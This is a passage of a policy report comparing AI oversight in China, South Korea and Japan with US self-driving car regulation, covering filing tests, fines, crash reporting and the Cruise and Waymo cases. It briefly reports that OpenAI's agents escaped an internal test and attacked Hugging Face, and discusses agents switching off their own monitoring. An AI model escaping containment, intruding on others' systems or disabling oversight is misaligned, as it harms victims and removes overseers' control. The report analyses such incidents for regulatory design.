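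The new EU law moved ahead of both investigations. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May, a little over four months after the scandal began, though it took nearly seven more months to apply. That pace would be hard to repeat, because the ban would probably have taken much longer if a suitable bill had not already been under discussion. The Commission had proposed the wider bill in November 2025, before the scandal, and the EU wanted it finished before August, when the high-risk rules that the bill postponed were due to start, as Soares explained in *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The ban doesn't cover the images from January, so the EU still has to rely on older laws for those.

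Britain also has a blocking power, but Ofcom has to apply to a court for an order. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that the process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can start the process only while a breach continues, so a company can avoid an order by changing its service, even if it could easily reverse the change. An interim order requires about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require companies to take temporary measures in urgent cases, with safeguards.

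The Commission can already order interim measures under the Digital Services Act. With a similar power, Ofcom could have ordered X in the first week of January to switch off the editing of real people's photos and leave the rest of Grok running. Ofcom would have had to act on suspicion, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, but it could have targeted the feature causing the harm. It still could not have restricted the same feature in Grok's own app unless Parliament had also extended the Online Safety Act to cover it.

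## China, South Korea and Japan: prior filing, grace periods and no fines

Indonesia and Malaysia acted against Grok only after its pictures had spread. China tries to prevent such cases by requiring officials to check a chatbot before it opens to the public. South Korea has a general AI law with small fines, which it has not begun to impose. In 2025, Japan passed a law that has no fines, but it already plans to add some.

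### China: approval before launch

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also an office of the Communist Party. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required some companies to assess a service's security and file it with the authorities before offering it to the public. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that the duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost any public chatbot. A laboratory that only trains a model, or a company that uses one internally, does not have to file.

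A chatbot normally needs two filings. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial branch. For the second filing, the company tests its own model and submits the results, along with its rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also question the model themselves. If they are satisfied, the service gets a number that the company must display. A product that only calls somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter registration.

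China calls this a filing, but a company that fails cannot launch, so it works like a licence. In one respect it is a fairer licence than the improvised American one, because companies can read most of the test in advance. A technical committee published the test in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires a company to:

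- sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful;
- write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it ought to answer.

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a model that answers nothing.

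The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. A draft had proposed up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version refers officials to the penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly, order it to correct the fault or suspend the service.

An amendment in force since January 2026 added an article on AI to one of those older laws, the Cybersecurity Law. The article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. It gives developers no specific new duties. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for grave security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which probably matters more to a chatbot company than the article on AI.

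The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns, in which its local offices concentrate on one problem for a few months. In the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which began in April 2025, it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and 3,700 accounts and removing about 960,000 pieces of content. Like the inspection counts that Stigler criticised, these totals are hard to judge without knowing how many products officials examined, how serious the breaches were, and how many products soon returned under another name.

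### Who studies AI safety in China

China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. In February 2025 several universities and state-backed laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. The association is a network of researchers with no power over companies.

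The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own models and also tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main public funder of university research, has included the alignment of large language models in its grant programmes.

This work has had limited influence on what companies must prove. The filing test mostly covers what a chatbot writes. China's guidance on losing control of AI is in a separate, voluntary governance framework, which the standards committee revised in September 2025. A developer whose agents escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would not yet have reached the filing stage.

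### Whether the filing protects users or the party

Filing lets officials see a product before it can hurt anyone, and they do not need to prove harm afterwards. It also strengthens deterrence. Anyone can see that a well-known chatbot has no filing number, so detection is almost certain, and the company loses its whole Chinese market if officials remove the product. The industry has still grown under this system. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed the national filing in 2025 alone.

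The strongest objection is that the same test also shields the Communist Party from criticism. The first group of risks in the 2024 standard concerns "core socialist values" and includes incitement to subvert state power and harm to the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in services such as medical advice. A chatbot that frankly discusses the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could therefore fail the same assessment as one that encourages self-harm.

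The limit on refusals makes the political control more thorough. A model must answer some questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company has to train it to give answers that officials will accept and cannot just have it refuse all political questions.

Other countries also restrict what chatbots produce, and the Interim Measures contain ordinary protections, such as duties to handle complaints and to keep children from becoming dependent on a service. But in Britain or the EU, companies can challenge the regulator's decisions in court and journalists can freely criticise them. Chinese users have little way to find out whether a model failed its test because it was dangerous or because it was politically awkward. Another government could adopt prior testing with a different list of questions, but it would need those outside checks to stop officials from extending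 the list to protect themselves.

The identity rules raise a similar concern. China's earlier provisions on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters media, require providers to verify users' real identities before serving them, for example by phone number or identity card, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. This makes it easier to trace dissidents as well as people who create fraudulent videos.

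### What the Chinese registry proves

China has better evidence than most countries that companies went through the required procedure. Between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 748 services completed the national filing and 435 applications built on filed models were registered locally, by MLex's count. Another 48 services and 46 applications followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

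But the registry lists only successful applications, and without the number that failed, readers can't tell how demanding the assessment is. A filing also shows only that a model passed once, and developers update their models often. During the 2025 campaign, officials acted against about three times as many products in a few months as had completed either procedure by the end of that year. This suggests that many small products were breaking some rule, but the comparison is rough because the campaign also covered tools that break other laws, such as apps for copying a person's voice without consent.

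### South Korea: a law in force and fines on hold

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT is in charge of it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, sets out three main groups of duties:

- Companies that offer generative AI or "high-impact" AI must tell users in advance that they are using AI. Companies may also have to label the output, especially realistic images, video and audio.
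- Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users, keep records, provide human oversight and be able to explain the system. The category covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, such as the assessment of schoolchildren.
- Developers of the largest systems must identify, assess and reduce risks. A system falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, as in California, and it also uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.

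A large foreign company without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative. A company counts as large if, for example, it had worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in the previous year or has a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met the criteria when the law took effect, according to Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*.

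The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, far below the European and Californian maximums. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: not telling users in advance about the AI, not appointing a required representative, and disobeying a corrective order. The ministry can therefore fine a company for neglecting its safety duties only if it finds the fault, orders the company to fix it, and the company refuses.

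Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, criticises the law because, if Grok undressed somebody in a photo, the Act would require only a label on the picture, and xAI would face a fine of up to 30 million won for leaving it off. Going by Chambers' list, xAI would apparently face even that fine only after defying an order. The person in the photo would have to rely on other laws, such as South Korea's ban on making sexual deepfakes for distribution, which carries up to five years in prison.

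### The grace period and the support desk

The ministry has put off nearly all fines for at least a year. It has also put off fact-finding investigations, except in rare cases of serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. The grace period is meant to give companies time to learn the rules and is due to end in January 2027.

In the meantime, companies deal with the state mainly through a support desk, which the Korea Software Industry Association, a trade body, runs for the ministry. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) reports that its staff include experts from the Korean AI Safety Institute and that consultations are confidential. Staff aim to answer ordinary questions within three days and difficult legal ones within 14, according to Kabar.

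Confidential advice is a sensible way to keep companies candid. The ministry still learns where its rules are confusing, and a group it set up to improve the law has reviewed the enquiries.

Jo (2026), in *"Interpretation Gaps" Throughout the AI Basic Act*, an article in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, counted 461 online consultations by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a product qualified as high-impact. By December the desk had received more than 1,000 enquiries in all. One complaint concerned invisible watermarks. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI-generated content with data that only machines can read, but the company must then also tell users at least once in words or speech, which removes much of the watermark's appeal.

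South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, and the AI Basic Act gave it a legal basis, which Britain's institute lacks. It studies AI risks and assesses the safety of AI systems, but it can't fine anyone. The ministry that enforces the Act also promotes the industry, as the American Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power before Congress split it up. The ministry spends most of its money on promotion. In March 2026 it announced 8.6 trillion won ($5.7 billion) for research and development in strategic technologies.

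### Whether South Korea should start fining

The ministry defends the law as "minimum regulation". South Korea is trying to build its own AI industry against much larger American and Chinese competitors, and small firms cannot afford big compliance departments. According to Park (2026), in *AI Basic Act to Tidy Its Terms and Keep Minimum Regulation*, the group reviewing the law agreed in its draft to keep this approach, partly because AI had not yet caused any particular problems in South Korea. The group also decided to deal with AI agents under the existing law and voluntary guidelines for now.

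Kim's *Employers Ask for a Longer Grace Period* (2026) reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation asked the government on 8 December 2026 to extend the grace period. The federation argued that the transparency standards were unclear and that the detailed duties for high-impact AI were not final. A developer quoted in the federation's report feared having to rebuild a system after following provisional criteria. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, had already criticised the Act's definitions as too broad.

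The employers have a point about the timing. The government is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to publish them in January 2027, but its final deadline is the end of June, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"No Room to Slow Down AI"* (2026). Fines could therefore begin months before companies know which products the strictest duties cover. The ministry could solve most of this problem without delaying all fines again. It could start fining companies in January for failing to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, because that duty does not depend on the definition of high-impact AI.

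The strongest objection is that the rules are too weak. Civil society groups called them "virtually non-existent" when the government published a draft decree in November 2025, according to Sangeun Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*. A company with yearly revenue of 1 trillion won takes in 30 million won, the maximum fine, in about 16 minutes, so the fine alone would hardly deter it even if detection were certain. The fine for disobeying a corrective order has the same ceiling, so an order gives the ministry little extra leverage. Seungmin Helen Lee, whose analysis uses the Grok example, proposes introducing higher penalties in stages.

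Some firms may still comply out of duty or concern for their reputation. But South Korea suspended most of its investigations along with the fines, so the ministry has had little chance to learn which companies followed its advice.

The evidence of compliance is correspondingly poor. Both sides quote a Startup Alliance survey of 101 start-ups, conducted in December 2025, before the law took effect. Lee reports that 98% did not feel ready, while Kim reports more exactly that only 2%, about two companies, had made a plan and were preparing. The survey cannot show what start-ups have done since, and it did not cover the large firms whose products most Koreans use. The 1,000 enquiries show that some companies were trying to understand the law, but not whether they went on to comply.

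### Japan: a law without fines

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The government says on its page *Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Use of AI-Related Technology* that it introduced the Act because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were worried about the risks. The Act created an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, and required a national plan. The cabinet adopted the first plan in December 2025.

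*Review of the AI Act* (2026), a news report by Japan's Nihon Jiji Shimbun, describes the two provisions of the Act that matter most for safety. Under Article 16, the government gathers information about AI, analyses cases in which its improper use has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Neither article carries a penalty, so if a company refuses to comply, the government can rely only on publicity and any other laws that apply.

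Supporters favoured this approach mainly because Japan wanted more investment in AI and already had laws against many of the harms, such as fraud, privacy breaches and child pornography. Before the vote, the minister in charge, Minoru Kiuchi, answered a question in parliament about sexual images made with AI. He said that if existing law could not easily deal with a case that threatened people's rights, the government would investigate under Article 16 and then offer guidance, according to Kokkai Marugoto Navi, a website that follows parliamentary debates.

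Such a case arose in January 2026, when the Cabinet Office, which administers the Act, asked X to make immediate improvements to Grok. Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said on 16 January that X had not yet responded (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). She promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures" if the situation did not improve. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the next step might be guidance under the Act.

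The government's next step up from a request was more formal advice. There is no good evidence that the Japanese request contributed to the restrictions X announced that month. X did not reply, which suggests that it did not treat the request as urgent.

### Why Japan now wants penalties

In October 2026 the Cabinet Office set up a working group of seven lawyers, academics and business representatives to reconsider the law. Their discussions produced the most useful evidence on how the voluntary system had worked. One member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 was working in some areas and not in others. Another noted that the article covers rights violations that have already happened, which makes it unclear whether officials can demand a report when harm is only likely.

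The group's draft outline of 18 November states that the government had made inquiries under Article 16 and that some companies had not cooperated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Outline of the AI Act Review* (2026) notes that the draft does not name the companies or the inquiries. The strongest objection to Japan's model is that it depends on the consent of the companies it most needs to question, and the government has now provided an example. The government also gave up its only sanction, bad publicity, by not naming the companies.

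The admission is weak evidence about companies in general, because the outline gives neither the number of refusals nor the total number of inquiries. It could reflect refusals by one company or by many. There is also no published count of the companies that followed official advice.

Under the outline, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders. The rules would cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. They would address only a few dangers, such as cyber-attacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. Existing laws and guidance would continue to cover other dangers.

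The penalties would be "indirect", meaning that a company could be punished for withholding a required report or disobeying an order, but not simply for having poor safeguards. South Korea's law already works much like this. The approach suits a government whose main problem has been getting answers, and it avoids penalising a company for misjudging a risk that nobody understood. It is weaker against a sudden disaster, because a company would face no penalty under this law for its first serious mistake. A member of the working group had suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties for threats to public safety.

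Among the companies consulted, Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and duties before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer owned by SoftBank, wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services, since otherwise the burden would fall on Japanese firms.

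On 27 November a government panel set out a draft bill to add penalties to Japan's AI law (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). The maximum penalties would be 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and a year in prison for individuals, and the bill would also allow on-site inspections (Faisal, *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, 2026). Parliament has not yet passed the bill, so companies can still decline a request without being fined.

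The bill would also give more work to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024 inside a public technology agency. The institute evaluates models and publishes guides on how to test them. The education ministry separately funds research on making language models transparent and reliable, at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The November outline does not settle how far the safety institute's role would grow. If the institute began to supply evidence for orders, companies might become more careful about what they showed it. But some companies have already refused to cooperate with the government even though it could not punish them.

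## US road safety: one agency with all three jobs

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, pays for research, writes advice and binding standards, investigates defects, oversees recalls and seeks penalties. Since 1966, American officials have had the power to make carmakers answer their questions, which Japan's government is still seeking over AI developers. They now use that power on self-driving cars, whose AI can injure people directly.

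### From research to standards

NHTSA's engineers test vehicles and driving technology at a centre in Ohio, and the agency pays universities and contractors for further studies. It uses the results to write legally binding safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance, so a car can go on sale in the US without government approval, unlike a chatbot in China.

Research can take a very long time to become a standard. In 2016, after years of research on automatic emergency braking, 20 carmakers promised to fit it voluntarily. NHTSA made it compulsory in 2024, with a deadline of 2029. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA announced a move to delay the deadline until 2031, 15 years after the carmakers' promise.

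No federal standard yet covers how a self-driving car must behave in traffic. NHTSA's 2017 guidance listed 12 safety issues for developers to address, such as what the car does when its software fails, and invited companies to publish their own safety assessments. The agency could not make them do so. In January 2025 it proposed another voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing automated vehicles, according to the law firm Foley.

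NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, now wants binding rules. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes his plan to identify "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, with objective tests for each, before President Trump's term ends. The agency will begin by asking the public and the industry for comments.

In the meantime, Morrison has advised the industry by letter, writing in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that he called this "a functional insufficiency" and planned meetings with developers that month. The letter imposed no penalty, but companies had good reason to take it seriously because NHTSA can open a defect investigation.

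### Mandatory crash reports

NHTSA began collecting evidence long before it had a standard to enforce. In June 2021 it ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and those involving driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. It has amended the order three times.

The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). If the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash, the company has five days to report when:

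- somebody dies or goes to hospital;
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a car;
- an airbag inflates;
- a tow truck takes a vehicle away (for self-driving cars only).

Companies file monthly reports on less serious crashes of self-driving cars, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, even a news story or lawsuit it has not checked.

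It is usually clear whether one of these triggers has been met. A company knows whether an airbag inflated, for example, whereas California's emergency office had to decide whether the attack by OpenAI's agents met a threshold of catastrophic risk.

A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that hid one crash would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, so the cap matters only to companies that hide many.

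NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies can ask it to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its makers designed it for. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether the software was at fault.

Earlier versions of the order required a first report of a serious crash within one day. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety".

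### The Cruise crash

The best-known test of the order involved Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath. It then began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

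Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call the next morning. Their spoken summary left out the dragging, and a technical problem kept that part of the crash video from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. That day Cruise gave the agency the full video and filed its written report, which had to describe what happened after the crash but did not mention the dragging. The follow-up report on 11 October also omitted it, and Cruise did not correct the account until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

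California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, had also met Cruise on 3 October. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) says that the footage Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the rest of the video ten days later.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 16 October. Two crash reports filed under the order, including the one about this crash, helped prompt it (NHTSA, *Investigation PE23018*, 2025). On 7 November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that a car with the new version would have stayed where it was.

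### Who took Cruise off the road

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| By 27 October 2023 | Cruise | Stopped driverless service nationwide |
| 7 November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 vehicles |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty and two years of extra reporting |
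| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine |
| 10 December 2024 | GM | Ended funding for robotaxis |

The permit suspension did the most to stop the cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main grounds, that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. California could not stop Cruise's cars in other states. Cruise grounded those itself within three days to "earn public trust", according to Hull and Welch's *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

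The first penalty came about eight months later. Cruise had offered $75,000 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. In a ruling, the commission asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full account. Cruise eventually agreed to that amount, which was the maximum, according to Claims Journal (2024).

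NHTSA did not explain in its consent order how it arrived at the $1.5 million penalty. If each of the two faulty reports counts as a violation from the day Cruise filed it until the correction, the violations total 54 days, or $1.505 million at the 2025 daily maximum. NHTSA may therefore have got about as much as the law allowed for those two reports, though Cruise also had to amend four others.

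In the criminal case, Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to put off prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated with the government and ran a safety compliance programme.

All three penalties were for withholding information, not for running over or dragging the pedestrian. She received $8 million from Cruise in a settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). That is almost four times the $2.1 million the company owed the authorities.

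GM chose to end Cruise's robotaxi business after putting more than $10 billion into the company since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand, and expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year. The combined penalties equalled less than a day of those savings. It is hard to believe that GM would have closed a promising business over the fines, but the suspension may well have contributed, since Cruise lost a year in which competitors could keep carrying passengers.

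The closure also makes it hard to tell whether the consent order worked. The order required Cruise to report its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks every 90 days, and to meet NHTSA quarterly. GM stopped funding the service less than three months after the order, so the agency had little time to learn from these reports.

The Cruise case may have taught other companies to report crashes promptly. When a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Investigation PE26001* (2026). This is only one example, and Waymo might have done the same without the Cruise case.

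### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Investigation PE25013*, 2025). American drivers generally have to stop for a bus with flashing red lights because children may be crossing. The agency did not find the problem through its crash data. The order does not require a report when a car illegally passes a bus without hitting anything, because that is not a crash.

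By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so and whether it had fixed the software, but she did not order a pause (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. The company said it had updated every affected vehicle in November. It could do this because it owned the whole fleet, whereas in an ordinary recall many owners never bring in their cars.

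But the update did not solve the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot penalise anyone, began looking into further incidents in Austin in January 2026. The NTSB put the number of recalled vehicles at 3,067. NHTSA opened a "recall query" on 9 November to find out why the remedy had failed, because most of the known violations had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

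More than a year after the first investigation opened, the outcome is one recall, an inadequate repair and a second inquiry. There is no public report of a penalty. The recall was still useful because it put the defect on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific promise to check. But it relied on Waymo's own account of the repair, and the agency took most of a year to challenge that account formally.

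California again used a quicker and narrower measure, barring Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

### How far the combined model works

Crash reports gave NHTSA's investigators evidence in the 2023 case and in an earlier inquiry into Cruise cars that braked too hard, which also ended in a recall (NHTSA, *Investigation PE22014*). An agency that only funded research could have noticed the same pattern, but it could not have demanded Cruise's video or compared it with a report that Cruise was legally required to complete truthfully.

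NHTSA has made much less use of the data in setting standards. It has collected crash reports for five years but is still preparing to ask which driving skills it should test. One difficulty is that the reports do not include miles driven, so on their own they cannot show whether one company's cars crash more often than another's, or more often than human drivers. The Cruise consent order required mileage data only from Cruise.

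The agency is also slow. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the defects office was missing its own targets for finishing investigations. The Cruise inquiry took 15 months, and NHTSA closed it partly because the company's self-driving software was no longer on public roads.

Staff cuts can't have helped. In February 2025 NHTSA laid off 4% of its roughly 800 employees. The agency had grown by 30% under President Biden and was still considerably larger than before that growth (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). Many of the roughly 30 people laid off reportedly worked in the office that assesses the risks of self-driving cars (TechYes, *NHTSA staffers evaluating the risks of self-driving cars were reportedly fired*). One of them said the cuts could weaken the agency's understanding of the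 technology.

Elon Musk was leading the government's cost-cutting at the time, while NHTSA had open investigations into his company Tesla. That was a conflict of interest, but it does not prove that anyone chose the staff for dismissal because of it. The government was dismissing recent hires across many agencies, and an office working on a new technology probably had many of them.

NHTSA is also at some risk of capture. Its legal duty is to reduce crashes, deaths and injuries. Unlike the old Atomic Energy Commission, it has no explicit duty to promote an industry, but its current leaders have taken on part of that job anyway. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes federal agencies pursuing a "deregulatory agenda while promoting innovation". Some of this is harmless, such as a proposal to drop the brake pedal from cars that no human will drive. Looser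 crash reporting is more worrying because the agency needs those reports to find defects.

### What general AI models could borrow

The reporting order would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could require a report whenever an AI agent enters somebody else's computer without permission or switches off its own monitoring, and the developer would not have to estimate the risk of catastrophe first. The school bus case shows why the requirement should also cover dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody.

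NHTSA's order also covers prototypes on public roads. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover a model that escaped from a test before its release. For AI, the equivalent of a public road might be any test system with a route to the internet.

California's permits suggest an option between a warning and a total shutdown. The state took away Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep its permit to test with a human on board, and it kept Waymo off freeways while allowing it on city streets. A regulator could similarly allow a company to keep offering a chatbot but bar it from letting the same model act on other computers without supervision.

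Other parts of the system depend on car crashes being hard for a company to hide. Crashes leave wreckage and witnesses, and police often attend. An AI agent can break into a system without even its developer noticing, and OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. Under the deterrence condition, the same penalty would deter less because detection is less likely.

A car also has a defined use. Officials can list what it must do, such as stopping for a school bus, and test each task on a track. People use a general-purpose AI model for writing software, getting medical advice and much else, so no list of tests could cover all the ways it might fail. Regulators could still test for particular dangers, such as the ability to break into computers.

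A developer could recall a model that runs only on its own servers by updating or withdrawing it everywhere at once, as Waymo does with its cars, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The most important difference is the size of the worst accident. NHTSA can learn from many small failures because a single faulty car usually injures only a few people. Even so, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. If a model's first serious failure could cause a catastrophe, a regulator would need to find the fault before release. NHTSA's system for self-driving cars does not require anyone outside the company to do that.

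## Penalties, money and staff compared

American road-safety officials can demand up to about $139 million from a company for a related series of violations, while South Korea's AI ministry can demand up to about $20,000. Such different limits are easier to compare when applied to one imaginary developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue and models powerful enough to fall under every law on advanced AI.

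### The same company under four laws

A fine deters only if the chance of punishment is greater than the gain from the breach divided by the fine. That gain might be $500,000 saved by skipping a required safety test, or an extra $60 million made by releasing a model a week before finishing its risk assessment.

| Law | Highest fine | Time the company takes to earn it | Chance needed to outweigh $500,000 | Chance needed to outweigh $60 million |
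|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | $600 million | 11 days | 0.08% | 10% |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes | 50% | Impossible |
| Japan's draft bill | $628,000 | 17 minutes | 80% | Impossible |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | $20,000 | 32 seconds | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the gain is larger than the fine, so the company would profit even if the regulator caught it every time.

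The table overstates the deterrent in South Korea and Japan, where a first failure to take safety precautions would carry no fine. California could multiply the penalty by proving several violations, but it would need to prove more than 60 to cancel a gain of $60 million. Penalties under the older unfair competition law could total far more.

The Californian, Japanese and Korean limits are fixed sums, so they deter larger companies less. For a company with about $21 million in annual revenue, Japan's proposed maximum equals 3% of revenue, which is the EU's rate. That fine would be significant for a company of that size, but the developers of the most advanced models are hundreds of times larger.

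Even the maximum fine under the EU's rules for AI models is low by European standards. The same company could owe up to $800 million under the GDPR, $1.2 billion under the Digital Services Act, $1.4 billion under the AI Act for selling a banned AI system, and $2 billion under Britain's Online Safety Act. So European regulators can fine a developer more for mishandling personal data than for failing to manage the risk that its model helps someone make a biological weapon.

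The required 10% chance of punishment assumes that the company pays the maximum fine immediately. Italy fined OpenAI about 40% of the most that the GDPR allowed. If the European Commission also charged 40% of its maximum, the imaginary company would pay $240 million and the required chance would rise to 25%. If the company paid three years after the breach and could earn 15% a year on the money until then, the fine would be worth about $158 million at the time of the decision, and the required chance would rise to 38%.

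The chance of a fine has to account for the whole case, including any appeal. A regulator that detects half of all breaches, proves half of those and wins four appeals in five will collect a fine for only 20% of breaches. These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for AI. The annulment of Italy's fine shows how much an appeal can matter.

Orders to withdraw a product can cost much more. If the company made a fifth of its revenue in the EU, it would lose about $11 million in sales for each day it was off the market. After 55 days the lost sales would exceed the largest fine under the rules for models. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost sales, but it would start at once and grow until the company complied.

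Improving the chance of detection and proof takes investigators, and the public bodies that deal with advanced AI have few of them.

### The money and staff of three public bodies

| Body | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including more than 40 on AI safety (June 2026) | €46.5 million at the start |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, including about 90 technical staff (August 2025) | £100 million at the start; roughly $80–90 million a year in 2026 |
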